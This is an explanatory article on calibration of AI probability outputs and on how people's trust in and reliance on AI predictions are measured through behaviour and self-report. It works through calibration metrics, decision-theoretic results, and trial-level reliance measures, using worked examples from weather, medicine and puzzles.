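# Calibrated probabilities and human reliance on AI predictions, with trust measured by behaviour and by self-report

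## Calibration, trust and reliance

Many AI systems attach a probability to each prediction. For example, a weather model might give a 70% chance of rain, or an image classifier might label an object "pedestrian" with 99% confidence. The usual test of these probabilities is calibration, which means that over many predictions, events the system rates at 80% should happen about 80% of the time. Designers widely assume that people will trust a calibrated system more and use it better. Whether they do depends on both the model and the people using it. The terms for describing the model, calibration and discrimination, come from forecasting and machine learning, while the terms for describing how people respond, trust and reliance, come from research on how people work with automation.

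### Stated probabilities and observed frequencies

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, describe a model that predicts rain with 90% probability on certain days. If rain falls on only 70% of those days, the model is overconfident, because its predicted probability is higher than the observed frequency. If it falls on 97%, the model is underconfident. Both are forms of miscalibration. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so it cannot be judged from a single day. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see a dry day after about one in ten forecasts of 90%.

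In classification the probability usually concerns the system's own answer. The model picks a label and reports a confidence score, the probability that the label is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration for this case as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. In words: of all the predictions with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct. No practical system meets this exactly. No finite sample could confirm it either, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share the same value.

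Researchers sort predictions into bins and work with averages. The most common summary, the expected calibration error (ECE), is the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency across the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. Suppose a forecaster covers 100 days and uses only three probabilities.

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Gap |
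|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.16, so the stated probability differs from the observed frequency by 16 percentage points on average.

That is a large error, though Guo and colleagues measured a slightly larger one, 16.5%, in a 110-layer image classifier. Most of the networks they tested had errors between 4% and 10%. A much older five-layer network was less accurate than the 110-layer one on the same images, but its ECE was only 4.9%. They don't claim to have proved the cause, but their explanation is that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, and further training can still lower the loss by raising its confidence.

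ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so an overconfident system and an underconfident one can have the same ECE. Because it is an average, it can also hide one very bad bin, which is why Guo and colleagues also define maximum calibration error as the largest single gap (0.20 in the table). Small bins also make ECE noisy. With 40 days in a bin, chance alone would typically move the observed frequency of a perfectly calibrated 90% forecaster by about five percentage points.

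### Telling one day from another

A second forecaster, covering the same 100 days, knows that it rains on half the days at this time of year and forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning. Rain falls on 50 of the 100 days, so the ECE is exactly zero. But the forecast can't help anyone choose a day for an outdoor wedding, because it is the same every day. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that the overall frequency of an event (its base rate) is always a reliable forecast, though hardly an informative one.

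The second forecaster lacks discrimination, also called resolution, which is how well the stated probabilities separate cases with one outcome from cases with the other. The first forecaster has some discrimination, even though the stated probabilities are wrong, because rain fell on 30% of the days with a low forecast and 70% of the days with a high one.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes in both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0, and lower is better. A 90% forecast adds 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it does not. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the standard way of splitting the score into parts:

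$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_k w_k (f_k - o_k)^2 - \sum_k w_k (o_k - b)^2 + b(1-b)$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of all forecasts that fall in bin *k*, $f_k$ is the average stated probability in that bin, $o_k$ is how often the event happened in it, and $b$ is the base rate. The first term is calibration error, which meteorologists call "reliability" even though a higher value is worse. The second is resolution, which lowers the score. The last term depends only on the weather, so forecasters can't change it.

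For the first forecaster, the calibration term is 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.032, and resolution is also 0.032. The penalty for overconfidence therefore cancels the gain from discrimination, and the score is 0.032 − 0.032 + 0.25 = 0.25. The forecaster who always says 50% gets the same score, 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

The two forecasters have the same Brier score, but the first is much more useful because people can use that forecaster's record to correct the forecasts, while the second forecaster's record shows nothing to correct. Anyone who knows the first forecaster's record can read "90%" as 70% and "10%" as 30%, and the corrected forecasts have a Brier score of 0.218.

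*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that this split holds for proper scoring rules in general, not only the Brier score. Proper scoring rules are scores that forecasters cannot improve by stating a probability they don't believe. Machine-learning papers often merge the last two terms into one, which *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) calls refinement error.

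### Recalibration after training

Reading "90%" as 70% is a crude form of recalibration. In practice, an engineer recalibrates a trained model by using data it has not seen to fit a function from its raw outputs to better probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so a case with a higher raw probability never ends up below a case with a lower one. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found the most effective method on most of their datasets, divides the network's raw scores by a single number *T* before converting them to probabilities. A *T* above 1 moves the probabilities towards an even split, and a *T* below 1 moves them towards certainty. The label with the highest score stays the same whatever *T* is, so accuracy does not change. Isotonic regression can change accuracy by moving a few cases across the 50% line, but usually only slightly. When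 Nizri and colleagues applied it to a network trained on Australian weather records, ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.008 while accuracy went from 79.5% to 79.7%. On loan data, ECE fell from 0.064 to 0.006 while accuracy went from 80.5% to 80.6%.

The forecast researchers Zhu and Ebert state that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. If a model cannot tell two kinds of case apart, recalibration will make its probabilities reflect that uncertainty accurately, but the model will still be unable to distinguish the cases.

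How well the correction works also depends on where the model is used. Guo and colleagues assumed that the data for fitting the correction and the data for testing it came from the same source. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that when the data shift, calibration error rises consistently across models, even after temperature scaling. A diagnostic model that is very well calibrated at one hospital may be overconfident at another with different patients.

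Because recalibration barely changes a model's accuracy, researchers can show two groups the same answers from the same model and change only the probabilities. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a preprint, describes such an experiment with 300 novices and a classifier of white blood cells that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy, and another saw recalibrated ones.

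### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

In this literature, trust is a person's attitude towards a system, the belief that one can depend on its predictions when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is what the person does with a prediction, which may mean following it, ignoring it or adopting part of it. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its user to understand completely. Later researchers have emphasised that trust does not determine reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe trust as subjective perception and reliance as observable behaviour, and cite evidence that measurements of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Some researchers still blur the distinction by calling the behaviour "demonstrated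 trust".

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students and found both trust without reliance and reliance without trust. The students trusted their teaching assistants, who had taught the material before and knew where people struggle, but seldom asked them anything for fear of looking incompetent. They relied on AI tools without trusting them. One student, for example, called AI terrible at maths but used it anyway because nothing else was available at two in the morning. The sample is very small, and the researchers had only the students' own accounts of how much they relied on either source. Still, the students' reasons for using or avoiding a source are easy to believe, and none of them concerns whether its answers are correct.

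A much larger sample gives similar but less clear evidence. More than 30,000 people took the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of the respondents who use AI coding assistants or agents use them every day. A Japanese trade-press report on the same survey, ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感*, adds that only 6.6% trust AI for important decisions, while nearly half trust it when they can verify its work. Developers seem to choose where they rely on AI, so these results don't show pure reliance without trust. They mostly use the tools to debug and to write code in areas they know, where they have some chance of catching a mistake, and only 20% use them to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. The figure for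 daily use also doesn't measure how often developers accept what the tools produce.

How much a person relies on a system does not show whether that reliance is appropriate. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time will do well on most tasks, but Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying and accepts wrong answers as readily as correct ones.

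### Calibrated models and calibrated trust

Researchers who study people gave the word "calibration" a second meaning. Wischnewski et al. (2023) describe trust as calibrated when a user's perception of a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. Trust calibration is therefore a property of a person, whereas statistical calibration is a property of a model's probabilities and can be checked without involving users.

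Calibrated forecasts and calibrated trust can each exist without the other. A farmer who has followed the overconfident forecaster from the table for years, and has learnt that "90%" means only that rain is more likely than not, has well-calibrated trust in a poorly calibrated forecaster. Suppose an engineer then recalibrates the forecasts, so that the same days are labelled 70%. A tourist who treats every 70% as a certainty has poorly calibrated trust, even though the forecasts are now calibrated. The farmer may also be worse off, at least for a while, after growing used to marking the forecasts down.

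Calibration can also describe people's own probabilities, which is a third use of the word. In the blood-cell experiment, participants gave their own probabilities, and *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* applies the calibration term of the Brier score to them. The experimenters varied the model's calibration and measured the participants'. A claim that a display "improves calibration" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose calibration is meant.

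A common assumption is that calibrated probabilities tell users when to follow a prediction, so that they accept it at 95% and check it at 55%. Guo and colleagues wrote that good confidence estimates help to establish trustworthiness with the user, and gave the example of a diagnostic network that should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. Their experiments tested networks and included no users. The assumption holds only if people take a stated probability at roughly face value and then act on it. Eight years after that paper, Nizri and colleagues observed that researchers still knew little about how people's reactions to calibrated and uncalibrated models differ.

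Researchers can measure trust by asking people about it or by observing their behaviour, and Nizri and colleagues did both. Participants in their rain experiment saw a forecast, rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, learnt whether it had rained, and then rated how much they trusted the model. The researchers suspected that people find it hard to say exactly how much they trust a model, and that the correlation between actions and forecasts might measure trust better. Observation is also incomplete. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of conversations with AI systems show what users say next, but not their private beliefs or most of their later decisions.

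Even an observed decision can mislead about trust. Nizri and colleagues imagine a couple who hear that there is a 30% chance of rain on their wedding day and move the party indoors. The forecast favours a dry day, so an observer who measured trust by whether the couple followed it would record distrust. But the couple may have fully believed the forecast and found a 30% risk of rain too high for their wedding.

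## What theory says calibrated probabilities can do for a user

### Acting on a forecast

Suppose an organiser must decide in the morning whether to move an outdoor event indoors. Moving costs 30 whatever the weather, and being rained on outdoors costs 100. If the chance of rain is *p*, staying outdoors costs 100*p* on average, so moving is cheaper when *p* is above 30%. In general, acting is cheaper on average when the probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) describe every potential user of a weather forecast by this ratio alone.

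The organiser doesn't know the true chance of rain, but a calibrated forecast is enough to decide whether to move indoors. Rain falls on 20% of the days with a forecast of 20%, so on those days staying outdoors costs 20 on average and moving costs 30. The same calculation works for every other forecast value, so no rule that uses only the forecast can beat treating it as the true chance of rain. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) states this as a theorem that holds for any costs. A farmer who covers a crop when the forecast reaches 5% and an organiser who moves at 30% can use the same forecast, and the forecaster doesn't need to know anything about either of them.

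Suppose an overconfident model predicts a 10% chance of rain on days when the true chance is 35%. The organiser stays outdoors, expecting to lose 10 on average, but loses 35 on average. Moving would have cost 30, so relying on the forecast costs an average of 5 on each such day. If the true chance were 25%, staying outdoors would still be right and the error would cost nothing. Miscalibration costs this user only when the predicted and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the 30% threshold.

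ECE is a rough guide to how much a user can lose by trusting a model's probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that ECE gives an upper bound on this loss for any decision with bounded payoffs, but that the bound is loose. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, proposed measuring the loss directly. Their measure, calibration decision loss, is the largest loss in payoff that a user could suffer by trusting the predictions in any one decision task.

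How much a forecaster's overconfidence costs depends on the user. The table shows this for the overconfident forecaster from the previous section, whose "10%" meant 30% and "90%" meant 70%. It gives the average daily cost over the same 100 days for four organisers who would each lose 100 if rained on but pay different amounts to move.

| Cost of moving | Knows only the base rate | Follows the forecasts as stated | Follows them after recalibration | Has a perfect forecast |
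|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 50 | 50 | 42 | 42 | 25 |
| 80 | 50 | 54 | 50 | 40 |

The organisers in the first and last rows would pay less if they ignored the overconfident forecasts. Recalibration saves them 4 a day, which only brings them back to what they would pay with no forecast. The organiser who pays 50 to move saves 8 a day by using the forecasts, with or without recalibration, because "10%" and "90%" are on the correct sides of a 50% threshold even though both numbers are wrong.

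### What calibration cannot add

The gain of 8 a day comes from discrimination. The forecast-verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, explains that someone who knows only the base rate pays either the cost of moving every day or the average loss from never moving, whichever is lower. The forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells organisers no more than the base rate. Even some discrimination may not help. After recalibration, the first forecaster's values are 30%, 50% and 70%, so an organiser whose threshold is 20% will still move every day.

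Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe calibration as ranging from coarse to fine, depending on how cases are grouped. A predictor is calibrated if its stated probability equals the average frequency of the outcome in each group. If all cases form one group, stating the base rate is enough, but if every distinguishable case has its own group, the predictor must state each case's true probability. The usual test groups cases by their stated probability, so it cannot detect differences between cases that share one.

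Recalibration does not make the groups any finer. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* uses a criterion from the statistician David Blackwell, under which one set of calibrated probabilities is more informative than another if it has the same average but is more spread out (a mean-preserving spread). Every possible user can then do at least as well with the more informative set. If someone pulls all their judgements towards 50% by a common formula, fitting a recalibration curve recovers the original values, so the change has added no information. A user who knows a model's record can correct its scores in the same way, as with the overconfident forecaster. In theory, then, a calibrated display only saves users the work of learning the model's record, though this may help a great deal if they will use the system only a couple of times.

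### When the user knows something the model doesn't

The threshold rule assumes that the user has no information beyond the score. Users usually have other information, which is a common reason for keeping them involved.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, each with 70% confidence, and 70 of them are correct. The user has already formed an opinion on each case and agrees with the AI on 50 of them. Because the user has information the model lacks, the AI is right on 45 of the 50 cases where they agree and on 25 of the 50 where they disagree. An answer given with 70% confidence is therefore 90% likely to be correct when the user agrees with it and 50% likely when the user disagrees. A calibration test that uses only the confidence scores and outcomes would not detect this difference.

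Not knowing about the split can be expensive. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs 100 and having an expert check an answer costs 40. At face value, each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, so acting on it has an expected loss of 30. That is less than the cost of a check, so the user accepts all 100 answers and loses 3,000. A user who knew about the split would accept the 50 shared answers, losing 500, and have the other 50 checked for 2,000, for a total of 2,500. If each question has only two possible answers, a user who always defers to the AI when they disagree will expect to be right in 70% of those cases but will be right in only 50%, the same as if they had kept their own answers.

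If the user also states a calibrated probability, the two probabilities alone don't determine how to combine them, because the right formula depends on where they come from. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a doctor and an AI both put a particular patient's chance at 70%. If both relied on the same scan, the chance is still 70%. If they drew on independent evidence, their odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9, or about 84%.

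Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied fixed rules that turn several agents' calibrated probabilities into an answer to a yes-or-no question. They proved that any such rule is less accurate than the least accurate agent in some situations, unless it essentially always defers to the same agent. They also found one kind of collaboration with a guarantee, in which one agent steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors.

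People may also combine the numbers badly in practice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a user who treats the AI's advice as independent of their own judgement even when both rest on the same evidence, a habit economists call correlation neglect. If the doctor and the AI have read the same scan, a doctor with this habit will believe the chance of disease is 84% when it is really 70%. Suppose treatment costs 80 and untreated disease costs 100, so that treating is the better choice only when the chance of disease is above 80%. The doctor treats, at a cost of 80, when not treating would have cost 70 on average. Without the AI, the doctor would have made the better choice. In the model, the effect of AI advice is the value of what it adds to the user's knowledge, minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. When the overlap in evidence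 is large, the penalty can exceed the value, so even accurate, calibrated advice can leave the user worse off.

### Scores that contradict the user's own judgement

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider a user who, other things being equal, is never less willing to act when the AI's score or their own confidence is higher. They call this natural decision policy monotone. Their first theorem shows that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user's confidence rises with the true frequency, but every monotone policy is worse than the best policy that uses the same score and confidence.

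Their smallest construction has three levels of confidence for the person and three scores for the AI. The table below shows how often a treatment helps for each combination of confidence and score. This is either a high or a low probability, set here at 80% and 20% because the proof doesn't fix the values. Only six of the nine combinations occur, and they are equally common.

| Doctor's own confidence | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
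|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | does not occur | does not occur |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | does not occur |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Each column averages to the AI's score, so the AI is calibrated. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because the treatment helps 20%, 50% and 60% of patients at its three levels. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the doctor and the AI are each right 60% of the time on their own. The best possible policy is right 80% of the time, but when the AI's score is 50%, it requires the doctor to treat if moderately confident and refuse if highly confident. Few doctors would think of trying that. The best monotone policy is right 70% of the time.

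A calibrated AI helps this doctor, but not as much as it could, because the score is calibrated on average over the doctor's levels of confidence but not within each level. A better model would not necessarily fix this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can arise even if the score is the true probability given the model's inputs, because the person may have information that those inputs leave out.

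The paper's use of "rational" for monotone users is open to some objection. A user who had the whole table would break the monotone pattern without being irrational, so the theorem is about what people are likely to discover from experience. It also proves only that such situations exist. The paper acknowledges that the table is highly stylised, though a single reversed pair of cells is enough for the argument to work.

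Their remedy is a condition called human alignment. Write *b* for the AI's score and *h* for the user's own confidence that the event will happen. Leaving aside an allowance for a small share of exceptional cases, the score is α-aligned if

$$P(Y=1 \mid b', h') - P(Y=1 \mid b'', h'') \le \alpha \quad \text{whenever } b' \le b'' \text{ and } h' \le h''$$

The condition is that the true frequency must not fall by more than α when neither the score nor the user's confidence falls. In the doctor's table it falls from 80% to 20% between two cells in the middle column, so α is 0.6. Some monotone policy is the best possible one if α is zero, and comes close if α is small. With a payoff of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, the shortfall is at most 2.5α, so an α of 0.02 means at most five fewer correct decisions in a hundred than under the best possible policy. The user still has to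 find that monotone policy, but it is now one they might plausibly try.

Multicalibration is one way to achieve this. It requires the scores to be calibrated within each of many subgroups at once. Computer scientists introduced it as a fairness condition for groups of people, but here the subgroups are the cases in which the user's own confidence is low, medium or high. If "80%" means 80% in each subgroup, the user's confidence no longer changes what the score means, and a higher score always goes with a higher frequency. In the doctor's table, a multicalibrated AI would show 20% or 80% in each cell, and a doctor who treated only when it showed 80% would be right 80% of the time. In the earlier example, the AI would show 90% when the user agreed and 50% when the user disagreed.

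This requires the user to commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's score, because the score depends on the user's confidence. Developers also need enough data to recalibrate separately at each level of confidence, including the rarest. Alignment is a weaker requirement because it concerns only the order of the frequencies, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect that algorithms built for it would need less data. They reanalysed earlier data on four tasks and found that people with AI advice beat the AI alone only on the best-aligned task, but they warn that a comparison between tasks cannot show that alignment was the reason.

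The problem also remains when the system makes the choice for the user. Some systems have a second model, called a rejector, which sends each case to either the person or the AI. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the rejector must be calibrated finely enough to distinguish the cases where the person is better from those where the AI is better. This gets harder as the person's skill depends more on information the system cannot observe, and at some point it becomes impossible.

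### The rational-user benchmark

People may do badly with an AI's probabilities because the display left out information they needed or because they used that information poorly. Researchers can distinguish these causes by calculating how well an ideal user would do in the same experiment. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a decision about whether to salt a car park. Salting costs 10 if it doesn't freeze that night, and not salting costs 100 if it does. The expected low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies, so the chance of freezing is equally likely to be about 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%.

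A rational user with no forecast knows only that the average chance is 8%, never salts, and loses about 8.0 a night. With the full forecast, the same user salts at the two higher probabilities and loses about 5.7. The forecast is therefore worth about 2.3 a night, which an experimenter can calculate before recruiting anyone. A display that shows only the expected temperature reads 5°C every night, so it is worth nothing. A participant who sees the full forecast and still loses 7 a night has either misread it or read it correctly and chosen badly.

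Recalibration usually doesn't change this benchmark. A rational user who knows the model's record will do equally well before and after, as long as recalibration doesn't give different scores the same probability. Any benefit to real users must therefore come from their making fewer mistakes with the same information.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to people who choose between their own answer and an AI's. It defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which they go with the AI. It splits the loss into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. "Discrimination" here refers to the person's ability to tell cases apart, not the model's.

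For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions with two possible answers. On 50 of them the AI has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other 50 it has a 30% chance. A person who always follows the AI gets 60 right on average, and one who never follows it gets 40. The baseline is the higher score, 60. A rational user who can tell the two kinds of question apart follows the AI only on the first 50 and gets 80 right on average.

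- Anna always follows the AI and gets 60. Her whole shortfall of 20 is reliance loss.
- Ben follows it on 50 questions picked at random and gets 50. His reliance level is exactly right, and his whole shortfall of 30 is discrimination loss.

Anna relies on the AI too much but still does better than Ben. A study that reported only how often people followed the AI would rank Ben above Anna.

Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, participants answered law-school admission test questions with AI advice, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had led people to overrely on it. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but showed that this reduced their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more, and a general warning to trust the AI less would not have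 fixed that. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational user would have gained almost nothing by combining human and AI judgements.

The size of these losses depends on how one estimates the ideal. When nearly every case is unique, the main calculation in the reanalysis assumes the rational user knows how each case turned out. This sets the benchmark too high and makes people look worse than they are. A coarser estimate that groups similar cases supported the same conclusions. The framework also covers only choices between two given answers, so it cannot be used to score someone who moves a numerical estimate partway towards the AI's.

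The same tool can be used to detect private information. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures how much extra information could raise the payoff above the best achievable with the information already in people's decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) makes the comparison in both directions. If adding the AI's predictions to the human decisions raises the achievable payoff a lot, the predictions contain information that people lacked or didn't use. A large increase from adding the human decisions to the AI's predictions means that people have information the model lacks, and average calibration may not be enough for them.

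### Predictions that experiments can test

When an experiment changes only the AI's probabilities, recalibration should change decisions mainly where it moves a score across the user's threshold. Recalibrating the same scores could therefore have no effect on decisions in a study with very high penalties for mistakes and a large effect in one with moderate penalties, even if participants read every number in the same way. Researchers can check this by setting explicit penalties. If participants instead decide for themselves how bad each mistake would be, as the couple planning a wedding did, a null result is hard to interpret.

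A second test is how the advantage of calibrated scores changes over time. If people take scores at face value, those who see calibrated scores should decide better from the first trial. If people learn the model's record from feedback, the advantage should shrink as users of the miscalibrated version learn to correct for its errors. The theory does not predict how fast they learn, and it assumes that someone who reads "70%" treats it as 70%, which people may not do.

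When people have private information that the model lacks, the AI should be right less often than its score indicates in cases where they disagree with it. Scores calibrated separately for each level of the user's confidence should then help more than scores calibrated only on average. To test this, researchers have to record each participant's answer and confidence before showing them the AI's answer and score.

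The theorems give no basis for predicting how people will answer a trust questionnaire. The ideal user in these models has beliefs about probabilities and costs, and a calibrated forecast improves that user's decisions whether or not the user would call the forecaster trustworthy. Researchers who expect calibration to raise stated trust must also assume that people notice the better match between scores and outcomes and credit the system for it.

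## Inferring trust from what people do

Most behavioural studies start from a log of what the AI advised and what the participant answered. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers and found 25 that derived measures of trust from such logs. Eighteen of the 25 counted how often participants followed the AI's recommendations, but only four papers broke their measures down, for instance by whether the recommendation was correct. When correct and incorrect recommendations are counted together, a low count may mean that participants distrusted a good system or that they caught the mistakes of a bad one. Vereschak and colleagues prefer the term "trust-related behavioral measures" to "behavioral trust measures", because people can follow or ignore a system for reasons unrelated to trust.

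### One-step and two-step designs

In a one-step design, participants see the question and the AI's answer together and respond once. In a two-step design, they first answer alone, then see the AI's answer and may change their own. Only the two-step design lets researchers see whether the AI's answer changed the participant's.

Asking people to answer alone first may also change the behaviour under study. Answering alone takes effort, and people may be reluctant to take back an answer they have just committed to. Many real systems show their advice immediately, so a two-step experiment may understate how much people would rely on them.

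Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used both designs with puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a visual pattern from eight options. In the two-step version, participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, although the screen listed the AI's past accuracy as about 76%. In the one-step version, the AI was right on 60% of the puzzles, and the groups who saw its answers were right on 53.5% to 60.5%. People came much closer to the AI's accuracy when they saw its answer at once, which would fit a tendency to hold on to a first answer. But the puzzles and participants also differed between the two versions, so the comparison is only weak evidence of that tendency.

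### Ten trials and two users

The simplest measures are two fractions:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\text{final answers that match the AI's}}{\text{all trials}}$$

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{first answers changed to the AI's}}{\text{trials where the first answer differed from the AI's}}$$

Researchers usually express overreliance as a share of the AI's wrong answers and underreliance as a share of its correct ones.

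Suppose Clara and David answer the same ten yes-or-no questions in a two-step experiment. The AI is right on the first seven and wrong on the last three.

| Questions | AI | Clara, first → final | David, first → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | right | right → right | right → right |
| 4–5 | right | right → right | wrong → right |
| 6 | right | right → right | wrong → wrong |
| 7 | right | wrong → wrong | wrong → wrong |
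| 8 | wrong | right → right | right → wrong |
| 9–10 | wrong | wrong → wrong | right → right |

They both finish with seven correct answers, but which of them relies more on the AI depends on the measure.

| Measure | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Switch rate | 0 of 2 (0%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Overreliance | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Underreliance | 1 of 7 (14%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |

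Clara has the higher agreement rate and the higher overreliance, yet she never changed an answer. Her first answers happened to match the AI's on eight questions, including two that they both got wrong. In a one-step experiment with the same final answers, she would appear to rely on the AI more.

When there are few options, a person and an AI often agree by chance. If an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a person who never sees its answers is independently right on 70%, they will both be right on 56% and both wrong on 6%. They will therefore agree on 62% of the questions without any reliance on the AI.

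The switch rate avoids this problem by leaving out the cases where the person and the AI initially agreed. But it is often calculated from very few trials (two for Clara), and the number of trials differs from person to person. It also counts every change of mind as the AI's influence, although some people would have changed their answer anyway on a second look. A control group that gets a second attempt without any advice can show how often this happens.

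### No agreed set of metrics

Raees and Papangelis also give formulas for overreliance and underreliance, and these reverse the order of Clara and David. Overreliance is the number of initial disagreements in which the AI led the person to change a correct first answer to a wrong one, divided by the number of all initial disagreements. It counts only these changes, and comes to 0% for Clara and 14% for David. Underreliance is the number of wrong final answers given despite correct advice, also divided by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 50% for Clara and 29% for David.

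The narrower definition of overreliance is reasonable if the aim is to count the mistakes the AI caused. The underreliance formula is harder to defend, because its denominator includes disagreements where the person was right to reject the AI.

Their review covers 22 studies, chosen from 729 search results because they measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. No measure appears in all of them. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance, eight underreliance, eight the agreement rate and eight the switch rate. Ten use relative AI reliance, which is how often people switch when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Nine use relative self-reliance, which is how often people keep a correct first answer when the AI is wrong. David scores 50% on relative AI reliance (two of four cases) and 67% on relative self-reliance (two of three). Clara had only one case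 of each kind and kept her first answer both times, so she scores 0% and 100%.

Raees and Papangelis sort the studies into three views of appropriate reliance. Ten take a traditional view and compare only the AI's answer with the final one. Another ten take an "appropriateness" view and examine what people do when their first answer and the AI's differ in correctness. The remaining two take a "dominance" view and classify reliance by whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. The same behaviour can have a different name in each view. When David changed a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, he showed "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" in the appropriateness view and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. Clara's last two answers, where she and the AI were both wrong, are overreliance in the traditional view but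 do not count in the appropriateness view.

Researchers agree more about procedure. Twenty of the 22 studies used a two-step design and four used a one-step design, with some using both. The review left out studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so practice in the wider field is probably even less consistent. Raees and Papangelis call for standard metrics. In the meantime, researchers could publish each trial's first answer, AI answer, final answer and correct answer so that others can compute the measure they prefer.

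### Self-confidence and the choice to switch

People who disagree with an AI have to compare its chances of being right with their own. Suppose Erin thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and that she is right 85% of the time, so she keeps her answers. Farid thinks the AI is right only 60% of the time, but he is guessing on yes-or-no questions, so he switches to the AI's answers. A researcher who inferred trust from switching would conclude that Farid trusts the AI more than Erin does, even though he thinks it is less accurate.

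In Cohen and colleagues' two-step study, participants gave a first answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time if their confidence was 1 and 35.9% of the time if it was 5. Each extra point of confidence went with about 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after adjusting for whether the AI and the first answer were correct. Adoption therefore reflects people's confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the AI.

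The researchers describe their analysis of 206 disagreements among 27 master's students as exploratory. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 55% lower odds per point, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The analysis also doesn't separate differences in confidence between students from changes in each student's confidence over time. Some students may have been confident throughout and thought little of AI in general, which would produce part of the same pattern.

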